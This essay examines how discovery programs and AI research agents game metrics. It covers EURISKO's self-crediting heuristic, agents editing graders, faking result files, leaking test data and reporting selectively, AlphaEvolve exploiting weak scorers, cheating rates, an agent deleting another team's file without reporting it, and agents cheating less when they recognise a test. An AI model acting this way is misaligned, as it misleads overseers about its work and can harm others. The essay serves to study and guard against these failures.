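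When the equations are unknown, a program can first learn them from data, but a proof then applies only to the learned equations. *Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers* (Doshi, 2025) trains one network to approximate the motion and another to propose formulas. The program uses each formula's exact gradient to calculate how fast the formula's value changes under the learned motion at 10,000 states. It accepts the formula if this rate never exceeds a threshold such as 10⁻⁶. After learning a pendulum's motion poorly, the program accepted 0.8(p² + q²) + 0.3 sin(q), where q is the angle and p the momentum. This formula's value deviated by 15% on true trajectories.

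The check also ignores the scale of a formula's values, so 10⁻⁹x passes on the oscillator because it changes so slowly. During training, Doshi discourages constants by adding a reward for a large gradient, but that reward has no upper limit, while the reward for being conserved can never exceed 1. A large enough multiple of x can therefore outscore the energy. The success rates Doshi reports, such as 95% for the oscillator's energy, avoid both problems because they count only formulas equivalent to the known law.

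## How research agents satisfy a metric without doing the task

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a discovery program that looked for new concepts in fields such as set theory and circuit design. The program also created its own heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next, and rated their worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One of the earliest, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999. Lenat monitored it and found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program into code that the heuristics could not modify.

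EURISKO also found loopholes that involved no tampering. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game Traveller. Under one rule, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won the US tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat writes that most of these findings would be useless in real naval design, but he does not regard this as a failure, because the goal was to win the tournament. The same designs would have been metric gaming if a navy had used the game to plan real ships.

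### Empty answers, selective reporting and interference

EURISKO was a forerunner of today's *research agents*, AI systems that plan, run and report experiments with little supervision. A formula in a symbolic regression search can affect its score only through its values, but a research agent also decides which results to report and can often open the files that contain the test data or the scoring code.

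Suppose an agent has to find a formula that stays constant in recordings of the weight on a spring, and its score is the formula's variance. It can get a good score without finding a law in three ways:

- **Empty answer.** The agent submits sin²(x) + cos²(x), and the scorer correctly calculates a variance of zero.
- **Selective reporting.** The agent tests the formula x on many recordings and reports only a very short one, on which x hardly changes.
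- **Interference.** The agent edits the scoring code to print zero, or overwrites the position column with a single value.

One can tell these apart by running the original scorer on fresh data and including every result. The identity still gets a perfect score, but the other two methods no longer help, so only an empty answer matches a trivial invariant exactly. H59 is a case of interference because it falsified the record its rating depended on.

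In the Meta paper *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) divide the shortcuts they observed in research agents' work into eight categories. The table matches some of their examples to the three cases. The last column gives the expected result of an honest rerun.

| Case | What the agent did | Expected result of a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | Returned dummy text while a benchmark measured a language model's speed | The speed stays high |
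| Selective reporting | Reported the best saved version of a model when the task required the final one | The score falls to that of the final version |
| Interference | Added the test data to the training data, with up to ten copies | The score falls on fresh test data |
| Interference | Wrote false result files showing perfect performance | The perfect result disappears |

The dummy text raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens (pieces of text) per second. The benchmark counted these tokens correctly, but nobody could have used them.

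The cases can overlap. One agent edited the grader to keep only the best of several runs instead of averaging them, which combines interference with selective reporting. This raises the score even when the change to the method is useless. If the results of five runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best is on average 1.16 points above the mean.

Another agent used the fact that the test set contained equal numbers of each class and forced its predictions to match. Li and colleagues classify this as overfitting. The method would fail on a test set with a different class balance.

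### Exploits in AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches

Mathematical searches give some of the clearest examples of empty answers, because the scorer is often a program short enough to check by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works like the evolutionary searches used in symbolic regression, but its candidates are whole programs. A language model rewrites the better programs, and a scorer written by the user ranks the results.

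The closest parallel to a trivial invariant comes from *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026). Mathematicians can simplify a singularity, such as a sharp point on a curve, by repeatedly applying an operation called a blow-up. They can prove that this process ends by finding a ranking function, a quantity that falls as the process continues and cannot fall forever. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to write such a function using a fixed list of the singularity's features.

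In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve used signals that only tracked time, such as the number of exceptional divisors created so far. Each blow-up adds one divisor, so the negative of this number falls by 1 at every step, whether or not the singularity becomes simpler. Because this value can fall forever, it cannot prove that the process ends. Like sin²(x) + cos²(x), it passes the test by construction. The paper concludes that one cannot interpret a ranking function without knowing the test cases, features and penalties used in the search.

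In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several, but it also exploited weaknesses in the scorers. Some scorers checked only selected points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. Others relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

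One problem was to find how few triangles a large graph can contain. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them. Its edge density is the share of pairs joined by an edge, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs that together showed the lowest possible triangle density at every edge density. The scorer plotted each graph on a chart by its two densities, connected neighbouring graphs with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area under the lines.

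Using straight lines between points was a mistake because the lines can fall below the lowest possible triangle density. That minimum is 0 at an edge density of 1/2, and 2/9 at an edge density of 2/3. Halfway between them, a straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much area under the true curve as possible, which gave it a better score than the true optimum.

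The individual graphs were valid, but this answer implied something false, which an identity does not. Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because mathematicians had already proved the correct curve; on an unsolved problem, they could have mistaken the same score for a new record.

They replaced the straight lines with bounds that always hold. If a graph has triangle density t, the minimum triangle density is at most t at any lower edge density and at most t + 3d at an edge density higher by d. In the example, these bounds give 0.222 halfway between the two points, which is above the true minimum. No set of graphs could now score better than the optimum, and the search converged on the correct curve.

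Another problem asked for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first scorer did not require the distances to be exactly equal, according to a blog post by Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors (copied on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*). This allows degenerate polygons, because four vertices within a billionth of one another are almost the same distance from any other vertex.

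The paper's scorer divides the mismatch between the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. A mismatch of about one billionth in a cluster with a spacing of one billionth therefore becomes about one billion. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, but none in which every vertex has four.

### An agent rewarded for making hard benchmarks

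An agent that designs benchmarks can also satisfy its metric without doing the task. Li and colleagues built AutoBenchmark, in which a research agent writes tasks for other agents and tries to make them score low. A low score can mean that the tasks are difficult, but it can also result from a faulty grader or a requirement that nobody can meet. Li and colleagues point out that the research agent has an "easy degenerate strategy" of making the tasks impossible. Every solver then scores zero, just as the constant 5 has zero variance on any recording.

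The system runs for ten iterations:

1. The agent, based on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, writes ten tasks with instructions, source material, grading criteria and a reference solution.
2. The system runs the reference solution through the grader. If it scores below 0.9 out of 1, the agent has to repair the benchmark, with at most ten submissions per iteration.
3. Two solvers attempt every task. One is Muse Spark 1.1 itself, and the other is a weaker model, Muse Glimmer.
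4. Five language-model judges assess whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, whether it is correct, feasible and useful, and whether it is acceptable overall.
5. The next iteration starts from the version with the lowest solver score among those that passed all five judges.

A third solver, Nvidia's Nemotron, also attempts the tasks after each iteration, and Claude Opus 5 attempts the final selection. The agent never sees their results, so it cannot tailor the tasks to their weaknesses.

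These checks catch different failures. The reference solution exposes contradictory instructions and broken graders, but the agent writes both the solution and the grading criteria, so a solution could pass by using information the solvers don't have. The outside solvers reveal tasks that are hard only for the models in the loop, but their failure doesn't show whether a task is very difficult or impossible. The judges have to catch these remaining problems, but they also run on Muse Spark 1.1 and may share the agent's blind spots.

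One run shows why the reference solution was not enough. In its fifth iteration, the agent produced a benchmark on which Muse Spark scored 47.4, the lowest score in that run so far. The reference solution must have passed, because the system only starts the solvers if it does, but the judges rejected the benchmark as infeasible. The agent went back to the version from its third iteration and reached a score of 43.5 in the eighth, with the judges' approval.

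The judges also found that notes in one benchmark's source files gave away the answers, so even weak solvers got almost everything right. In another benchmark, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university home page. The judges could not have found either problem from the solvers' scores alone.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave the agent. The table shows the scores on the selected benchmarks, where a lower score means a harder benchmark. The bottom two rows are for Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether an agent can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism.

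| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose the topic | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without direction, the agent's main problem was that its tasks were too easy, and Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions. The agent did not resort to impossible tasks. With detailed instructions, the difficulty appears mostly genuine. Nemotron also scored low, so the tasks were not hard only for the models in the loop. Claude Opus 5 scored well above the others, which would be unlikely if most of the tasks were impossible. The comparison is limited because there was only one run without direction, and it produced a benchmark on a different topic.

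Human direction also helped during a run. In another benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, agents must fix bugs that make a model's training worse without causing an error message. After five iterations, Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then continued the run both with and without human advice. In the advised continuation, a person told the agent to set longer jobs, use complete source files and test how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the version selected from that continuation, compared with 88.1 in the one without advice.

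### Less reward hacking in a self-improving agent

Selecting for a high score does not always increase metric gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one research agent to rewrite the code of another. The rewritten code controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work, while the language model stays the same. The agent sees one set of scores as it works, but the system accepts a rewrite only if it improves results on hidden data. The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven.

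The researchers then tested the agents on a kind of task not used in the selection. Each agent had to speed up kernels, small programs that perform calculations on a graphics chip, and could see how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers inserted the kernels into training programs for three neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They used the gap between the two speed-ups to identify reward hacking.

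The starting agent reward-hacked on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The agent accepted at step 47 did so on 39%, and the final agent, accepted at step 85, did so on 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years reward-hacked on 39%, the same rate as the step 47 agent.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 combinations, so the final agent did better than the engineers' agent on a net of only three. The fall from 21 to 12 is larger, but it comes from the agents of a single run. All the agents used Gemini 3 Flash, so the rates might differ with newer models.

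Srikanth and colleagues say their measurements do not show which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a message added to every request for code, saying that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Another is a check that makes the model try again if it returns almost no code. The final agent also has a rule against choosing results with suspiciously high scores, but this is an unlikely cause because the rule never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on earlier test runs.

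The hidden data may also have helped, since a rewrite that improved only the visible scores had no advantage. Testing this explanation would require a comparison run that selects rewrites by the visible scores.

One accepted rewrite shows that changing how a scorer behaves is not always interference. A scoring script crashed on all its test cases if a single one failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues stress that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair probably raised the agent's grade, so it is weak evidence that the system would fix a fault that inflated its grade.

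### How often agents cheat

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that agents with no instruction to cheat did so in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured interference and related shortcuts by planting opportunities for them in text-based games, such as a hidden file with the solution or an exploitable bug in the game's code. A program recorded every use of these shortcuts, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour.

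Across 12 language models, agents used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of game series on average. The rate depended heavily on the type of shortcut. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of series. In separate tests with five models, agents generally cheated more as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

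More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of its safety tests. It covers 20 models and defines the reward-hacking rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also uses figures from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and InternetUA (2026), *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

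| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal explains that Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect, so these rates don't estimate how often agents give empty answers. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent did free up space, but harming another team is a different problem from producing a trivial formula.

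A model's cheating rate also depends on the test. Gray Swan reports the same rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a different benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

The same post reports that in one environment designed to tempt agents into cheating, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% after the author added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If the effect is real, tests that a model recognises as tests will underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

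Detection is another source of error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search records of agents' work for cheating. The model can miss cases, so the institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

Li and colleagues tested how well such monitors can identify the exact commands that involve cheating. Their test set, HackBench, contains 169 records of research agents at work. The agent cheated on its own in 41 of them, and the researchers inserted cheating into the other 128. The median record contains 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. A monitor can do better at the easier task of deciding whether a run contains any cheating, which is enough to calculate a cheating rate.

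## Which lessons carry over to objectives for research agents

Monitors miss many of the shortcuts that agents take, so much depends on how a person writes the objective in the first place. The search for invariants suggests an argument about how to do this:

1. A strong search finds the cheapest way to satisfy a score.
2. A score that rewards only agreement has empty solutions, as a constancy score has the constant 5.
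3. Requiring a consequence that an empty answer cannot yield removes many of these solutions. The derivative-pair criterion did this by asking for a slope.
4. Objectives for research agents often reward only agreement or improvement.
5. Such objectives should therefore require consequences of this kind.

The argument works best for open-ended tasks, where nobody has a correct value to compare the answer with.

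### Strong searches and cheap answers

In symbolic regression, the easiest answers to find are those that occur most often among short expressions. A language model doesn't draw its answers at random, so it won't necessarily produce a trivial answer first. In AutoBenchmark, the agent working without human direction wrote tasks that were too easy, although impossible tasks would have scored better.

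A longer search gives an agent more chances to find a shortcut. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden file containing the solution. The models often played several games before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always opened it again. A one-game test would miss much of this behaviour.

A better search does not always exploit its score more. In Srikanth and colleagues' self-improvement run, reward hacking fell as the agents improved, possibly because the system selected them on hidden data. The premise that better search leads to more exploitation therefore applies to whichever score decides what survives. Hidden data make some easy answers useless, but they don't exclude identities, which hold on any data.

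### Trivial statements in automated mathematics

Mathematicians have long dealt with empty answers from computers, because a program can generate endless true statements that nobody wants. Many programs now write theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems translated into Lean, warns that a file can pass Lean's checks without making any meaningful claim. In the simplest case, the theorem concludes only "True", which is trivial to prove whatever the original problem was. The language model DeepSeek-R1 often wrote such theorems, while GPT-5 tended to produce empty claims that some object exists.

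A common filter rejects any statement that an automatic proof routine can prove immediately. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) uses a routine called aesop for this and also checks that the conjecture is not already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A false conjecture passes both checks because aesop cannot prove it and Mathlib does not contain it, so the filter also needs a test of truth.

*MathlibLemma* (2026) used aesop to remove 289 of 4,317 machine-written lemmas, or 6.7%, and takes the low share as evidence that its program finds real gaps in the library. This may undercount the trivial lemmas, because aesop also fails on some easy statements. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives examples from a test of a similar filter on 24 statements. The filter caught 2 + 2 = 4 and other statements chosen to be trivial, as well as a theorem about even numbers that a language model had written when asked for an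 original one. But it passed the statement that a number is even exactly when 2 divides it, which is close to a definition. It rejected the claim that the sum of four even numbers is even and passed the same claim for n even numbers, probably because the general version needs a proof by induction. The paper counts both passes as correct, so "non-trivial" here means little more than that one routine failed to prove the statement.

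### Conjectures that must add something

Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the mid-1980s to propose inequalities between properties of graphs, used a stricter requirement. Its selection rule, the *Dalmatian heuristic*, accepts a candidate only if it has no counterexample in a stored table of graphs and improves on the accepted conjectures for at least one graph in the table (Davila 2024, *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*).

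Suppose the program looks for lower bounds on a property α. For each graph G, the accepted bounds f₁, …, fₖ combine into

B(G) = the largest of f₁(G), …, fₖ(G)

A new bound adds something only if it exceeds B(G) for at least one graph. For example, let α be the size of the largest set of points with no edges between them. Suppose the table contains three graphs: a triangle, a path of three points, and a star with four outer points.

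| Candidate | Triangle (α = 1) | Path (α = 2) | Star (α = 4) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| α ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject, adds nothing |
| α ≥ number of points with exactly one edge | 0 | 2 | 4 | accept |

The two accepted bounds now give the exact value for every graph in the table. No further lower bound can improve on them, so the search can stop. But the last bound is false in general. In a graph of two points joined by an edge, each point has exactly one edge, so the bound would require α ≥ 2, but α is 1. Davila calls such statements "table-true" and reserves "theorem" for statements with a proof.

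The heuristic can also accept a statement that follows from the definitions. Suppose the table has a column τ for the smallest number of points that together touch every edge. The points outside such a set have no edges between them, so α always equals the total number of points minus τ. If the program finds this lower bound first, no other lower bound can improve on it. Like c² + s² = 1 for the pendulum, it connects two columns defined from the same thing, and whoever chooses the columns has to notice this.

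Requiring a consequence therefore removes statements like α ≥ 0, consistent with the third premise, but it does not remove definitions restated in other terms or coincidences in the table.

### Objectives with and without a target

Many agents have to improve a measured quantity, such as a language model's error on held-out text. Like ordinary regression, this objective has an outside target, so a constant formula cannot satisfy it, but agents can still game it in other ways. Li and colleagues cite observations by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, some agents stopped training the moment the error reached the required level. METR needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish such brittle gains from legitimate ones.

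The fourth premise fits better when an agent has to report a finding. Nobody knows the right answer, so one can only check the report against the data, and the agent often decides how to analyse the data. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" belonged to one family. A statistical test on such groups can be arithmetically correct without providing any evidence about paralogs. A later audit found the mistake, which undermined that round's conclusion.

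*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. It contrasts them with software agents because data-analysis agents have no direct access to the experiments behind their data.

### Tests on null data

Researchers can check an agent without knowing the right answer by giving it *null data*, which contain no law, so any discovery is false. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent was given 11 datasets from published studies, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer between 0 (a strong no) and 100 (a strong yes).

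For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data in which they had shuffled every column independently. They also made small changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as renaming columns or adding irrelevant ones. They then applied two checks:

- The *Yes check* asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50.
- The *Overlap check* asks whether the answers on real and shuffled data have clearly different distributions. An overlap of 0 means complete separation and 1 means none, and the researchers set the limit at 0.2.

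Five datasets passed both checks. The agent's average answer to a question about student–teacher ratios was 55.8, a mild yes, but the question failed because the overlap with the agent's answers on noise was too high, at 0.28. A question about mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed with an overlap of 0.10.

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes is not well supported for six of the 11 datasets. For five of those six, the agent's average answer was already no. The danger is in relying on a single run, because the agent answered yes at least once for every dataset.

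The agent sometimes reported strong effects in the shuffled data. In some cases it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable result. An analyst who runs 20 independent tests on noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

An agent's stated confidence does not replace these checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how often repeating it would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, its estimates correlated at only 0.18 with the true frequencies.

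A null test also depends on what the shuffling destroys. Shuffling every column of a pendulum's recording leaves sin²(x) + cos²(x) constant, which exposes it as a false discovery. But if the recording stores the cosine and sine of the angle as separate columns, c and s, the same shuffling makes c² + s² vary, so it looks like a real law. Shuffling only the angular velocities, and keeping each c with its own s, exposes this identity too, because c² + s² stays constant while the energy varies.

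Biological data raise a similar problem. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three radiation biology findings from KOSMOS, an autonomous AI scientist, by comparing them with results for random gene sets. One finding was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. The paper acknowledges that random sets treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway depend on one another. A real pathway might therefore stand out only because its genes' expression levels rise and fall together.

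A result can also pass when the effect is real but tiny. Rewolinski and colleagues repeated their test with a null in which the other columns explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. On two datasets that had passed before, the agent also answered yes on this null. Its yes on the real data therefore does not show that the other columns explain more than 1% of the variation.

### Measures of interestingness

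Open-ended research has no agreed list of laws to check an agent against. Tests based on null data and contrast work without such a list, but they only reject answers. They cannot rank the many that remain, such as the energy, its cube and a minor special case. Researchers in automated mathematics have tried to rank results using measures of interestingness.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested several measures of interestingness in a program that starts with a few definitions and builds new concepts from existing ones, using the measure to decide what to develop next. The table shows how many of 180 concepts and statements based on a number theory textbook the program found on average in 60 seconds with each measure.

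| Measure | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Novelty of a concept's examples | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Few construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Measure evolved by a language model | 9.6 | 24.0 |

Novelty did little better than chance. The evolved measure did best, but the researchers had selected it for finding items on the list, so they could not have produced it this way in a field without such a list. Even their best measures rated equality too highly, which led to redundant and vacuous statements.

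*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) looks at which theorems mathematicians single out instead of using a fixed list. In Mathlib, for example, contributors note the main results of each file. The study compares such a theorem with an unmarked one from the same field and records how often a measure ranks the marked one higher. Chance would do so 50% of the time. The length of the proof relative to the statement does so 69% of the time, a combination of features 78%, and a language model that reads the statement 76%. Adding the model's rating to the features raises the figure to 81%.

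Single measures have obvious counterexamples. Gangloff points out that a routine calculation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

The combined measure is weakest at telling a theorem from its close variants, which matters for detecting redundant results. A language model wrote dull versions of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker forms. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the original first in 33% of the groups of theorems and their variants, compared with 21% for a random choice. They tended to rank special cases above the originals.

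These results come from theorems that people wrote for other reasons. A search that tries to maximise the measure could do much worse, for instance by producing long routine calculations. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) note in *OMNI* that an agent can exploit a novelty measure with superficially different but trivial solutions, and they use a language model as the judge instead.

They tested this in a simplified version of Minecraft with 15 useful tasks, 90 dull repeats such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. The program made any task that the judge labelled boring a thousand times less likely to be chosen, and the agent learned more than it did without the judge. But the dull tasks were easy to recognise, and no program was generating tasks to score well with the judge. An interestingness score is therefore safer for sorting answers that have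 already passed other tests than as the objective itself.

### Knowledge in the criterion and the final choice

A criterion that reliably finds laws may already have those laws built into it, an objection Hillar and Sommer raised against the 2009 score. Building in more knowledge gives a more definite answer but narrows what a program can discover.

The objection is weaker for requirements that any law should meet, such as predicting something new or ruling something out. But even applying a general requirement takes some knowledge of the subject, such as which data columns are linked by definition, or which motion is impossible and can serve as a control. If the objective states this knowledge, readers can separate it from what the agent claims to have found.

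People also made the final choice in 2009, and Schmidt and Lipson already knew the physics. Their success is therefore evidence that a program can produce a good shortlist, but not that it can work without people. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about benchmarks, calling the choice of which problems matter "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

A person can read ten formulas but not ten thousand reports, so an objective that removes empty answers is useful because it leaves a list short enough to read, even if it cannot pick the best of the rest. The biologist who worked with DiscoveryAgent compared the experience to supervising an early-stage graduate student, who handles well-defined analyses but needs direction and occasional correction.

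### Five rules for writing an objective

1. Score known-bad candidates before the search starts. Schmidt and Lipson checked their many-variable formula on the double pendulum's energy, and it passed. Had they also tried the angle θ₁, they would have seen that it passes too. The test should include a known-good candidate as well, because a score can reject true laws, as the constancy gate in Ray's benchmark can reject an energy close to zero.
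2. Run the whole search on null data, including the agent's choice of method, and repeat it. In the tests by Rewolinski and colleagues, five runs were enough to classify most datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more.
3. Require contrast. The answer must name something that could have happened and that it rules out.
4. Check the answer under conditions that the agent did not choose. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) builds this into the search. One agent proposes statements, and a sceptical agent decides which data the first one sees. The sceptic loses as much as the other gains when a statement turns out to be provable enough.
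5. Keep the score outside the agent's control. A separate computer is not always sufficient, because, as Li and colleagues point out, an agent can often infer how the scorer works and shape its answer to fit. Limiting the number of submissions reduces what it can learn. If the agent finds a fault in the scorer, it should report the fault to a person instead of repairing it.

Checks that use bad candidates, null data or contrast mainly guard against empty answers. Having someone else choose the conditions guards against selective reporting, and using an outside scorer guards against interference with the scoring.

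### A regularity in training logs

Suppose a company has logs from 300 training runs of language models and asks an agent to find a regularity in them. The logs record the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, along with the perplexity, the number of training steps and settings such as the peak learning rate. The numbers here are invented. In these runs, the loss after t thousand steps is

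L(t) = E + A/√t

where E and A differ from run to run. The agent does not know this.

A naive objective would reward a formula for keeping the same value throughout each run. Perplexity is defined as e raised to the power of the loss, so ln(perplexity) − loss is zero in every row of the log. This formula would get a perfect score, but it describes only how the software fills in the log. Requiring the value to differ between runs would exclude it, but the peak learning rate would still pass because it is a fixed setting of each run.

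The logs do contain a real regularity:

(L(t) − L(4t)) / (L(4t) − L(16t)) = 2

Each time the amount of training quadruples, the loss falls by half as much as the time before. If it is 4.0 after 1,000 steps and 3.0 after 4,000, it will be 2.5 after 16,000. With random errors of 0.01 in the loss, the ratio of each drop to the previous one varies by about 0.075, so this real regularity scores worse on the naive objective than the definition of perplexity does.

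A revised objective asks for a prediction. The agent studies 240 complete runs. For the other 60 it sees only the first 4,000 steps and has to predict the loss after 16,000. Its score is

1 − (squared error of the agent) / (squared error of a simple baseline)

The regularity correctly gives 3.0 − (4.0 − 3.0)/2 = 2.5. The definition of perplexity gives no prediction, which the scorer must count as a failure. The learning rate can help only if it carries information about the final loss.

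The choice of baseline shows why a trial on null data is useful. An obvious baseline is the last loss the agent can see. Suppose this loss averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the final loss averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If one now shuffles the final losses between runs, the beginning of a run no longer says anything about its end. The baseline's average squared error is then

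0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.50

An agent that predicts 2.5 for every run has an error of 0.3², or 0.09, and scores 0.82 on data with no connection to discover. The same answer scores 0 when the baseline is the average final loss.

To apply the remaining rules, someone other than the agent chooses the 60 runs and includes model sizes missing from the other 240. The final losses stay on a computer the agent cannot reach, and the agent submits one answer.

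Some unwanted answers still get through. An engineer may have renamed a log file "best" after the run ended, so the file name contains information about the final loss. A large neural network may predict the losses accurately without producing a readable formula, as happened with the planetary orbits. If all 300 runs lowered the learning rate on the same schedule, the rule may fail on other schedules, and nobody will know until someone tests it on one.

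The agent may also have recalled the formula from published work on training curves. The company can use the published formula as the baseline, so that only an improvement on it counts. If the logs contain no pattern beyond what that formula describes, even a perfect agent will score about zero.
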